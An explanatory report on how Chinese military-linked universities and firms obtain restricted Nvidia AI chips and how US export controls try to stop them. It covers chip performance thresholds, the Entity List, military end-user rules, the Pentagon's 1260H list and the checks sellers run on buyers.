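# How Chinese Military-Linked Organisations Obtain Advanced AI Chips, and How US Screening Tries to Stop Them

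## The chips, the buyers and the US rules in outline

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. It sets tighter limits on named Chinese organisations with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export controls, administers both through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

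Chinese purchasing records suggest that some restricted chips get past the US limits. For its November 2026 report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. It found universities and research institutes, several of them close to the defence industry, buying restricted chips made by the US company Nvidia or renting servers that contain them, always through suppliers inside China. A tender shows that an organisation wants something and an award notice names a supplier, but neither proves that a chip arrived.

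### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work simultaneously, each multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Neural networks, the programs behind language models and image recognition, consist almost entirely of that operation. To train a network, engineers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, after each pass. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, but the computation must be repeated for every question or camera frame. The same hardware also speeds up physical simulations, such as the flow of air over a wing.

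The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University quotes the military uses of AI that worried the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it tightened its rules in 2023, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. BIS was mainly concerned with the largest models, whose developers spread a single training run over thousands of linked chips.

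Much of the work in Chinese records is smaller. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips each. According to Reuters, the contracts covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A university institute's contract in April, worth 375,000 yuan, called for at least 24 A100 chips to simulate structures and fluids. Reuters does not link either job to a particular weapon. An order for eight or 24 chips is easy for a small reseller to fill and hard for an inspector to notice.

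### Total processing performance

US rules rank chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the industry habit of counting one multiplication and one addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies, usually 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. If the score varies with bit length, the highest counts.

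Nvidia advertises that the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparse data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, which is half that, or about 989 trillion operations per second. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so this equals 494.5 trillion multiply-and-adds per second, and the H200's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is 16,000 per chip, which matches the figure above after rounding.

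A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, and the H200's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic circuits in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. CSET suggests that officials may have added the density test because they feared Chinese firms would buy weaker chips in larger numbers to train the same models. Some chips below these thresholds fall into a less tightly controlled class.

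Six Nvidia chips recur in the Chinese records and the US rules. The TPP column applies the formula to each chip's rated peak speed.

| Chip | Release year | TPP (approx.) | Standing for sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review possible on paper |
| A800 | 2022 | 5,000 | Needs a licence; refusal likely |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review possible on paper |
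| H800 | 2023 | 15,800 | Needs a licence; refusal likely |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,400 | Just under the published thresholds; Commerce imposed a licence requirement by letter in April 2025 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | Needs a licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The 2022 controls applied only to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

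Press accounts are more absolute than the table. Reuters, for example, describes the A100, A800 and H100 as banned. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case licence review to data-centre chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The A100, H100, A800 and H800 all fall under both limits. However, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a product's total shipments to China to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, so the limit for those two chips is probably close to zero. "Banned" is best read as "illegal to export without a licence that the seller is unlikely to get".

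### Who counts as military-linked

Military-linked organisations include PLA units, the clearest case, and state-owned defence groups such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) and the arms maker NORINCO.

Seven Chinese universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", have long-standing ties to the defence industry: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They also teach non-military subjects to ordinary students. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, also supply the PLA.

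Private companies are the hardest to classify, because China's leaders have long wanted civilian industry to serve the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the policy a central part of defence policy. Under Xi, it is meant to help the PLA draw on civilian technology and make it easier for civilian firms to bid for defence contracts. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

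The study covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership. State companies and defence-affiliated research institutions still took eleven of the top fifteen places.

Even with these numbers, it is unclear which firms should count as military-linked. Counting any firm that has sold the PLA two software packages would include hundreds of small companies that sell mostly to civilians, very few of which the United States restricts. A definition limited to the PLA and the big defence groups would leave out a large part of the PLA's supply chain. The disagreement is about how easily a chip, or the work done on it, passes from a civilian owner to a military one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned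 in November 2026, argued that sales to China keep Chinese customers dependent on US technology. Some members of Congress answer that the same chips can speed up weapons design and intelligence analysis.

McFaul and colleagues can show who sells to the PLA, but they use only public notices and rely on what companies report about their own ownership. A contract for AI services also does not show that the winner passes chips along. They ask for evidence on each firm and want harmless collaboration to continue. Military-linked and harmless work can take place within a single buyer. Northwestern Polytechnical, for instance, bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026, according to the procurement record that Reuters found. US rules treat the university as one restricted party, whichever department places the order.

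### Two layers of control

If a chip passes the thresholds, its seller needs a BIS licence to send it to China, whether the buyer is a hospital or a missile institute. The requirement also covers resale from one Chinese company to another, which the EAR calls an in-country transfer, and chips that foreign factories make with US equipment. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the BIS category for countries under a US arms embargo. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which advanced chips needed a licence before November 2026, most of them included because BIS feared that chips would be sent on to other countries.

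Since late 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even when the delivery address is in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur. According to CSET, BIS adopted this rule because Chinese companies could otherwise set up servers abroad and train their models there. CSET expected BIS to judge a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case, but BIS has since tightened its policy and now presumes that it will refuse such applications.

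End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports of specified items need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Further rules cover military end users, organisations that BIS treats as part of a country's armed forces or as supporting them. These restrictions also apply to goods that the chip controls do not cover, so a processor that other buyers in China can get without a licence can still need one if a listed university orders it. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001. The Pentagon keeps a separate register of companies it says are Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, which does not by itself create an export licence requirement.

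Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse every application to export an advanced chip to China, so the buyer's identity made little difference to a lawful seller. From that month, BIS could approve an H200 for a commercial buyer in China, which meant that someone had to establish that the buyer was commercial and would remain the only user. The end-user controls must now keep these chips from military users, which the chip controls previously did by restricting sales to all Chinese buyers.

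### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China and Macau.
- 17 October 2023: in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS rewrote the thresholds, added 43 countries and, with effect from 17 November, extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
- 2 December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.
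- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 30 September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends list restrictions to foreign firms at least 50% owned by listed parties, only to suspend it on 10 November.
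- 15 January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips bound for China with case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered firms abroad still need licences for advanced chips.
- 9 November 2026: with its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027.
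- 19 November 2026: a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes took effect, with licences for chips in data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered firms, licences for five more countries, and the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the headquarters test began in November 2023 as a separate rule about buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the test, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025, exporters could reasonably ask whether the headquarters test still applied. After a year of confusion, BIS confirmed in the guidance, issued on 31 May 2026, that it did, because the test was older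 than the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

It is unclear how many chips went through in the meantime. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries, "very likely at scale". *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*, in Financial Express, cites one unnamed industry source's estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips. An Nvidia official replied that nothing had changed for the company because a Commerce Department letter already required it to seek licences. Neither the estimate nor the reply came with sales records.

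Lawyers quoted by Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, read the guidance as a clarification of existing law, although Beijing criticised it. A BIS notice from January 2026, four months before the guidance, supports their reading. In it, BIS said it was maintaining its presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. A seller who read that notice had little reason to think the test had lapsed.

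## How the Entity List and the military end-user rules work

The Entity List is the best known of the end-user controls in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in 1997 as a register of organisations with suspected links to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. Its present legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, according to BIS's rules, authorises the government to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security or foreign policy. The Act also lets BIS change the list without first asking for public comment, so a company may get no warning before a listing takes effect.

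BIS listed Northwestern Polytechnical University in 2001 over alleged missile-proliferation activities and military research, according to Reuters, which fitted the list's original purpose. In August 2008, BIS widened the grounds for listing and gave listed organisations an explicit right to ask for removal (BIS, 2008).

### The legal standard

Section 744.11 of the regulations, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, sets today's standard for adding a foreign party to the Entity List. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to show that the party broke any law. US courts also use "specific and articulable facts" to describe the grounds a police officer needs to stop someone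 briefly in the street.

The regulation gives five examples of conduct that can lead to a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the armed forces of governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism;
- supplying or servicing conventional weapons in ways that harm US interests;
- obstructing a US inspection of where goods have gone;
- creating enough risk of an export violation that officials want to review shipments in advance.

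None of the five examples mentions China's armed forces, but they are only illustrations, and BIS uses the general standard to list Chinese companies for military work. In September 2025 it added 32 entities, 23 of them in China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List*, the reasons included helping China's military modernisation and buying US goods for SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker already on the list.

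BIS may add a company to the Entity List if the company's government keeps blocking US inspections, because BIS then cannot tell whether the company follows the rules. This can happen even when the company has done nothing wrong.

The most recent additions to the Entity List, which BIS announced on 23 November 2026, are Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, reports that BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. A listing is therefore much weaker evidence than a conviction or an admission.

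### From proposal to publication

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department may propose a name. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait.

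Adding a name takes a majority, which means three votes if only the four regular members take part. Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. A case also moves up if a committee fails to reach a majority by its deadline.

These thresholds make it much easier to add an organisation to the list than to remove one. If Commerce, State and Defense all wanted to remove a company, Energy could block this by voting no, unless the others escalated the decision and won. A listed organisation can write to the chair to request removal, but it cannot appeal the decision under the EAR.

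Some removal requests succeed. In November 2025 BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trade, along with six aliases that it had attached to a different entry. *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025), by Arnold & Porter, which represented Arrow, attributes the decision to the committee's review of additional information. BIS says the committee also reviews the whole list each year to check whether the grounds for each listing still apply.

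After the committee decides, BIS drafts the amendment and publishes it. The procedure sets a deadline for the vote but not for publication, and exporters have no new duty until BIS publishes the name or notifies them individually. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, cites two unnamed people who said the committee had approved listings in 2025 for the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies. In June 2026 BIS still had not published them.

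### What an entry contains

Entries are grouped by country. Each gives the party's name, known aliases and addresses, with separate columns for the licence requirement and the licence review policy. Megaspeed's entry, for example, includes the alias "7Road International", a licence requirement "for all items subject to the EAR" and a review policy of "presumption of denial".

The phrase "all items subject to the EAR" covers US-made goods anywhere in the world and some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or rely on US technology, so it includes even ordinary office computers.

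If the review policy is a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal, but the applicant can try to persuade it to approve the licence. A policy of denial is stricter and gives the applicant almost no chance of doing so. Some entries set a more lenient policy for particular goods.

A licence is required whenever a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary that handles the goods on the way, the final recipient or the end user. If a distributor in Singapore sells a US-made server to an unlisted reseller in Xi'an that is buying it for a listed university, the distributor needs a licence because the university is the end user. BIS also withdraws nearly all licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without applying for a licence. The main remaining exception concerns civil aircraft safety and benefits listed Indian and Pakistani organisations.

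BIS can also list an address without a name, for example when several listed companies share an office or when it does not know who occupies the premises. The restrictions then apply to anyone who uses the address, including a company that changes its name but keeps its office. While BIS keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold, a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries at other addresses are restricted only if they have their own entries.

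More buyers are restricted than appear on the public list, because BIS can notify a single seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. It can do this, for instance, because the customer may be acting as a front for a listed party. The notice can be oral, provided a written version follows within two working days.

### Footnotes and goods made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia may never pass through US territory. BIS controls many such shipments through its foreign direct product rules.

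Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US control only if it meets two tests. It meets the first, which concerns how it was made, if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. BIS counts testing machines as essential equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some US equipment, so most advanced chips meet this test.

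The other test concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. BIS applies this test to a party on the Entity List by adding a numbered footnote to the party's entry. Under footnotes 1, 3 and 4, the item comes under US control if the seller knows that the party is involved in the transaction, or that the item will go into something the party makes, buys or orders.

| Footnote | Mainly applies to | Foreign-made goods it covers |
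|---|---|---|
| 1 (since August 2020) | Huawei and its affiliates | Goods made with specified US electronics, computing or telecoms technology |
| 3 | Russian and Belarusian military end users and buyers for their defence industries | Goods made with US technology from any category of the US control list |
| 4 (since October 2022) | Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips | Much the same as footnote 1, plus goods made with some information-security technology |
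| 5 (since December 2024) | Companies involved in China's advanced chipmaking | Specified chipmaking equipment |

A separate rule covers advanced chips, whether or not the buyer has a footnote. The November 2024 version covered foreign-made chips that the seller knew were bound for China or for a buyer abroad that met the headquarters test. A footnote therefore changes little for a Chinese buyer that wants H200s, but it matters for the buyer's other orders, such as a modest processor that a Taiwanese factory makes with US machines. Without the footnote, US controls may not cover that processor at all, even though the buyer is on the Entity List.

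BIS left footnote 4 out of the Megaspeed listing, which started a public argument about whether the listing covers chips made abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, since most of them come from Taiwan. A BIS spokesman, Thomas Wackman, answered that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

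BIS appears to be right about advanced chips. The separate rule for these chips now applies worldwide, and BIS kept this scope when it amended the EAR on 19 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The amendments, published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven listed firms operate. McGuire's objection still holds for weaker chips made outside the United States, which Megaspeed may be able to buy without a licence.

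### The military end-user rule

A buyer that is not on the Entity List may still face tighter controls because of its military work. Section 744.21 of the EAR (BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*) requires a licence if the seller knows that certain goods will go to a military end use or a military end user in China. Supplement No. 2 lists these goods. Most are items that other Chinese customers can buy freely, such as mid-range electronics, computers and aircraft parts. For Russia and Belarus, the same section covers every item subject to the EAR.

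The regulation defines military end use as building an item into military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair such equipment. Military end users include the armed services, the national guard, the national police and government intelligence or reconnaissance organisations. They also include any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. This can cover a university or a private company. A separate section, 744.22, sets stricter rules for military-intelligence bodies.

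This wording leaves unclear how much defence work makes a company a military end user. A missile institute obviously qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a software firm that earns 2% of its revenue from the PLA does. Many of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues found in PLA award notices may be in a similar position.

In December 2020 BIS began publishing a Military End-User List to settle some of these cases. The same committee votes on it under the same procedure. BIS explained in its notice on GovInfo that the government has already determined that the listed companies are military end users, so sellers do not have to work this out themselves.

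BIS does not claim that the list is complete, so a seller must still decide whether an unlisted buyer in China is a military end user. Outside China, the rule covers only the Chinese military end users that BIS has listed. It would not apply to a Chinese arms maker's sales office in Dubai unless BIS had listed that office, although the headquarters test would still restrict the office's purchases of advanced chips.

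A seller's duty towards unlisted buyers depends on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A seller with no reason to suspect a buyer does not break this rule by supplying that buyer. The Entity List is stricter, since a sale to a listed party without the required licence is a violation even if the seller never checked the name.

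Under paragraph (e)(3) of the rule, BIS also reviews an application with a presumption of denial if the goods need a licence for any reason and are going to a Chinese military end user. An H200 needs a licence for any buyer in China, so the paragraph applies to it. An unlisted PLA laboratory that asks for an H200 therefore faces the same presumption as a listed one, but only if the licensing officer realises that the laboratory belongs to the PLA.

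### The Pentagon's 1260H list

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, keeps its list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (Federal Register, 2026) announced the latest version in June 2026. The updated list has 188 entities, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, BYD, DJI and Baidu, according to *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List* (Jamison, 2026). That figure is the total, although the headline suggests that all 188 were new.

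The 1260H list mainly affects the Pentagon's purchasing, not exports. Since 30 June 2026, a separate law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with companies on the list.

| | Entity List | Military End-User List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | End-User Review Committee | End-User Review Committee | Pentagon |
| Reason for listing | Conduct against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Committee has found the party to be a military end user | Pentagon considers the company a Chinese military company |
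| Goods that need a licence | Usually all items subject to the EAR | For Chinese parties, the items in Supplement No. 2 | None |
| Effect on unlisted parties | Legally separate subsidiaries fall outside it for now | The underlying rule also covers unlisted military users in China | None |

Press reports often call both the Entity List and the 1260H list a "blacklist", which makes them easy to confuse, but a company can be on one without being on the other. Tencent has been on the 1260H list since January 2025, yet Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that, according to sources, it was among about ten Chinese firms that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy the H200 by May 2026. The Pentagon designated CXMT during the Biden administration, but CXMT has no published Entity List entry. Huawei is on both lists. Alibaba is on the 1260H list, while its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise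 Solutions, is one of the seven firms that BIS added to the Entity List in November.

### What a listing adds for a buyer in China

Every buyer in China needs a licence for an advanced chip, whether or not it is on the Entity List. The additional effect of being listed has changed over time. Reuters reports that in 2019 BIS tightened Northwestern Polytechnical University's entry, making licences for controlled US technology subject to a policy of denial in most circumstances.

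| Order | Unlisted civilian company in China | Northwestern Polytechnical |
|---|---|---|
| A100, early 2022 | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed; refusal in most circumstances |
| H100, 2023 to 2025 | Licence needed; refusal presumed | Licence needed; refusal in most circumstances |
| H200, since January 2026 | Licence needed; case-by-case review | Licence needed; refusal in most circumstances |
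| Processor well below the thresholds, 2026 | Generally no licence needed | Licence generally needed |

Until October 2022, the listing was the main legal barrier between the university and Nvidia's best chips. It then made almost no difference to such orders while BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for all of China. The listing became important again in January 2026 because, as Reuters notes, the new H200 policy did not lift the separate restrictions on listed organisations.

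The listing also applies when the university is the end user behind a reseller or handles the goods for someone else. Reuters reports that the January rules require safeguards to keep listed organisations from remotely using H200s that other Chinese companies import under licence, so an approved importer that rented its chips to the university would put its own licence at risk.

The listing also means that officials and sellers do not have to prove what kind of organisation they are dealing with. The university might argue successfully under the military end-user rule that an order for its management school is civilian, but the Entity List would still require a licence, and the order's purpose can matter only when BIS reviews the application.

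These rules cannot physically stop a chip that is already in China from changing hands. A Chinese reseller needs a US licence to supply a controlled chip to the university, but it may have no business in the United States and little reason to fear a US fine. The university's purchases through domestic suppliers in 2026 suggest that some resellers are willing to take that risk. A listing has the most effect on companies that want to keep buying from the United States or selling there.

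### How often BIS adds Chinese companies

BIS made no further additions to the Entity List for more than a year after BIS (2025), a rule published on 9 October 2025. In June 2026 Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the gap was already the longest in more than a decade. At a hearing on 14 July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained about the gap in additions of Chinese companies and accused President Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, replied that enforcing the existing list was important.

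The gap ended on 23 November, when BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other firms. The listing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, two weeks after he had resigned over matters that included an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. None of the seven firms is in China. One of them, Apex, belongs to Alibaba and buys computing capacity in Southeast Asia for it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous". Meeks's complaint therefore still held for companies located in China more than thirteen months after the October 2025 additions, though BIS had by then listed a Chinese-owned company elsewhere.

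Trade diplomacy is the most likely reason for the delay. Reuters' sources said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the gap but said it used many enforcement tools, including the Entity List, every day. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool.

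The Megaspeed case also shows how slowly BIS can act on a single company. US officials began investigating it in 2024, and Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the following month, about seventeen months before BIS listed the company. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days.

For chip sales, the most important companies missing from the list may be resellers. One of Reuters' sources said that in 2025 officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks because they sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and that none had been added to the list. Those sales already needed licences, so listing the resellers would not have made them any more illegal, but it would have cut the resellers off from lawful US goods and warned foreign suppliers who did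 not know what the resellers were doing. Another source made a similar point about little-known companies accused of supplying parts for Russian drones. The benefit might not last long, because a reseller can open a new company under another name. Luck compared the list to whack-a-mole, saying "you've got to keep whacking the moles".

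## How sellers and inspectors check a buyer

A reseller that reopens under a new name will usually pass a check against the Entity List, so US officials also expect sellers to find out who their customers really are. BIS reviews a sale in advance only if someone applies for a licence. Otherwise, the seller has to work out whether the sale needs one. In this process, known as end-user screening, the seller compares names with government lists, asks the buyer who will use the goods, looks for signs that the answer is false, and investigates any it finds before shipping.

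### Matching names against lists

Most sellers start with the Consolidated Screening List, a free online database that combines lists kept by the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. They include the Entity List and the Treasury's register of people and companies under financial sanctions. A careful seller searches for every party to the deal, including the freight forwarder.

Chinese names are hard to screen because a buyer can translate its name into English in several ways or use an abbreviation, and an exact search finds only the versions that the government has recorded. Approximate searches catch more variants but also return innocent companies with similar names, which someone has to rule out. Comparing addresses helps, because a company can change its name without moving. Under BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it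 is a warning sign if a customer's address is the same as, or similar to, a listed party's.

In July 2024, BIS urged companies to look up their customers on a separate website that flags firms reported to have shipped goods to Russia that it wants for its war in Ukraine, according to JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk*. A similar service for AI chips could cover the dozens of Chinese resellers that, according to one of Reuters' sources, officials had identified by 2025 but never listed.

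### Asking the buyer

The next step is an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer explains who will use the goods and for what. The BIS guidance, issued on 13 May 2025, suggests that a buyer of AI chips should state:

- its name, address, line of business and role in the sale, with a copy of its business licence if it is a new customer;
- whether it will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power;
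- the name and address of the next customer or the end user, if it knows them;
- where the equipment will be delivered and installed;
- where its own ultimate parent company and the end user's have their headquarters.

The buyer should also promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same conditions on to its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS suggests it attest that it is not letting anyone use that power to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

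A dishonest buyer can sign all of this, but the statement still lets the seller check details, such as whether the telephone number is in the same country as the supposed customer. It also puts the buyer's story in writing, which makes it easier for investigators to tell a seller who was deceived from one who took part. BIS warns that a buyer's unwillingness to attest to something may be a reason for suspicion.

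### Red flags

A red flag is a warning sign that obliges a seller to look further before going ahead with a sale. BIS has long published a general list, which includes a customer being vague about what the goods are for. It added eight more in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The May 2025 guidance adds another eleven for AI chips.

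Some of BIS's eleven red flags concern the customer's history, such as having bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or a sharp rise in purchases afterwards. Others concern the customer's identity, such as a home address on an order too large for personal use, little or no online presence, an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language, or a refusal to disclose where the parent company is based. A seller should also be wary if the supposed end user's address is a law office or a virtual office, or if the final recipient is a freight forwarder with no obvious need for AI servers.

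Tests based on dates will flag many honest companies. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a worldwide rush to buy AI chips, so a genuine cloud company founded in 2023 has no earlier purchases to show. Smugglers who read the guidance can get around these tests by buying a dormant company with an older registration date, which is not hard to do. The flags are better reasons to question a buyer than to refuse an order.

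The red flags about data centres are harder to get around because they concern electricity and buildings. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a customer ordering a hundred needs roughly a megawatt of power, plus cooling. BIS treats it as a red flag if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the equipment, or if a company that rents out computing power cannot confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China.

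BIS advises sellers to get written confirmation from the data centre that the named end user may operate there, and to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It asks for extra scrutiny of sites that can run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers, which is enough for about 8,000 H200s. A site visit can confirm that a data centre has room for an order, but the owner could still send the servers elsewhere.

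### Knowledge and the duty to ask

A seller that ships an H200 to an address in China without a licence breaks the rules regardless of what it believed about the buyer. Other restrictions, including the military end-user rule and BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of who will use the goods or how they will be used.

In US export rules, "knowledge" includes both actual knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability", as Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) emphasises. Officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

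If a distributor emails a sales manager to say that a batch of servers will go to a university in Xi'an, the manager has actual knowledge that they are going to China. If the distributor instead asks for power cables that fit Chinese sockets and will not say where it will install the servers, the manager may be aware of a high probability that they are going to China. If the manager then tells staff to stop asking about the site, that instruction becomes evidence against the company. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and the May 2025 guidance forbids it.

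If there are no red flags, BIS's general advice lets a seller rely on what the customer says. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire and can go ahead only if it finds an innocent explanation. Otherwise it should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, usually by applying for a licence. It cannot avoid the problem by passing the order to someone else, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from selling, financing, transporting, storing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace*, 2025).

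In its May 2025 guidance, BIS went further than the general advice and recommended checks on all new customers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries, even when nothing looked wrong. The checks were voluntary, but Arnold & Porter saw the guidance as an attempt to get companies to screen more strictly under the threat of enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale reported that a BIS official had told companies to expect larger penalties where red flags were present or checks had been inadequate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025).

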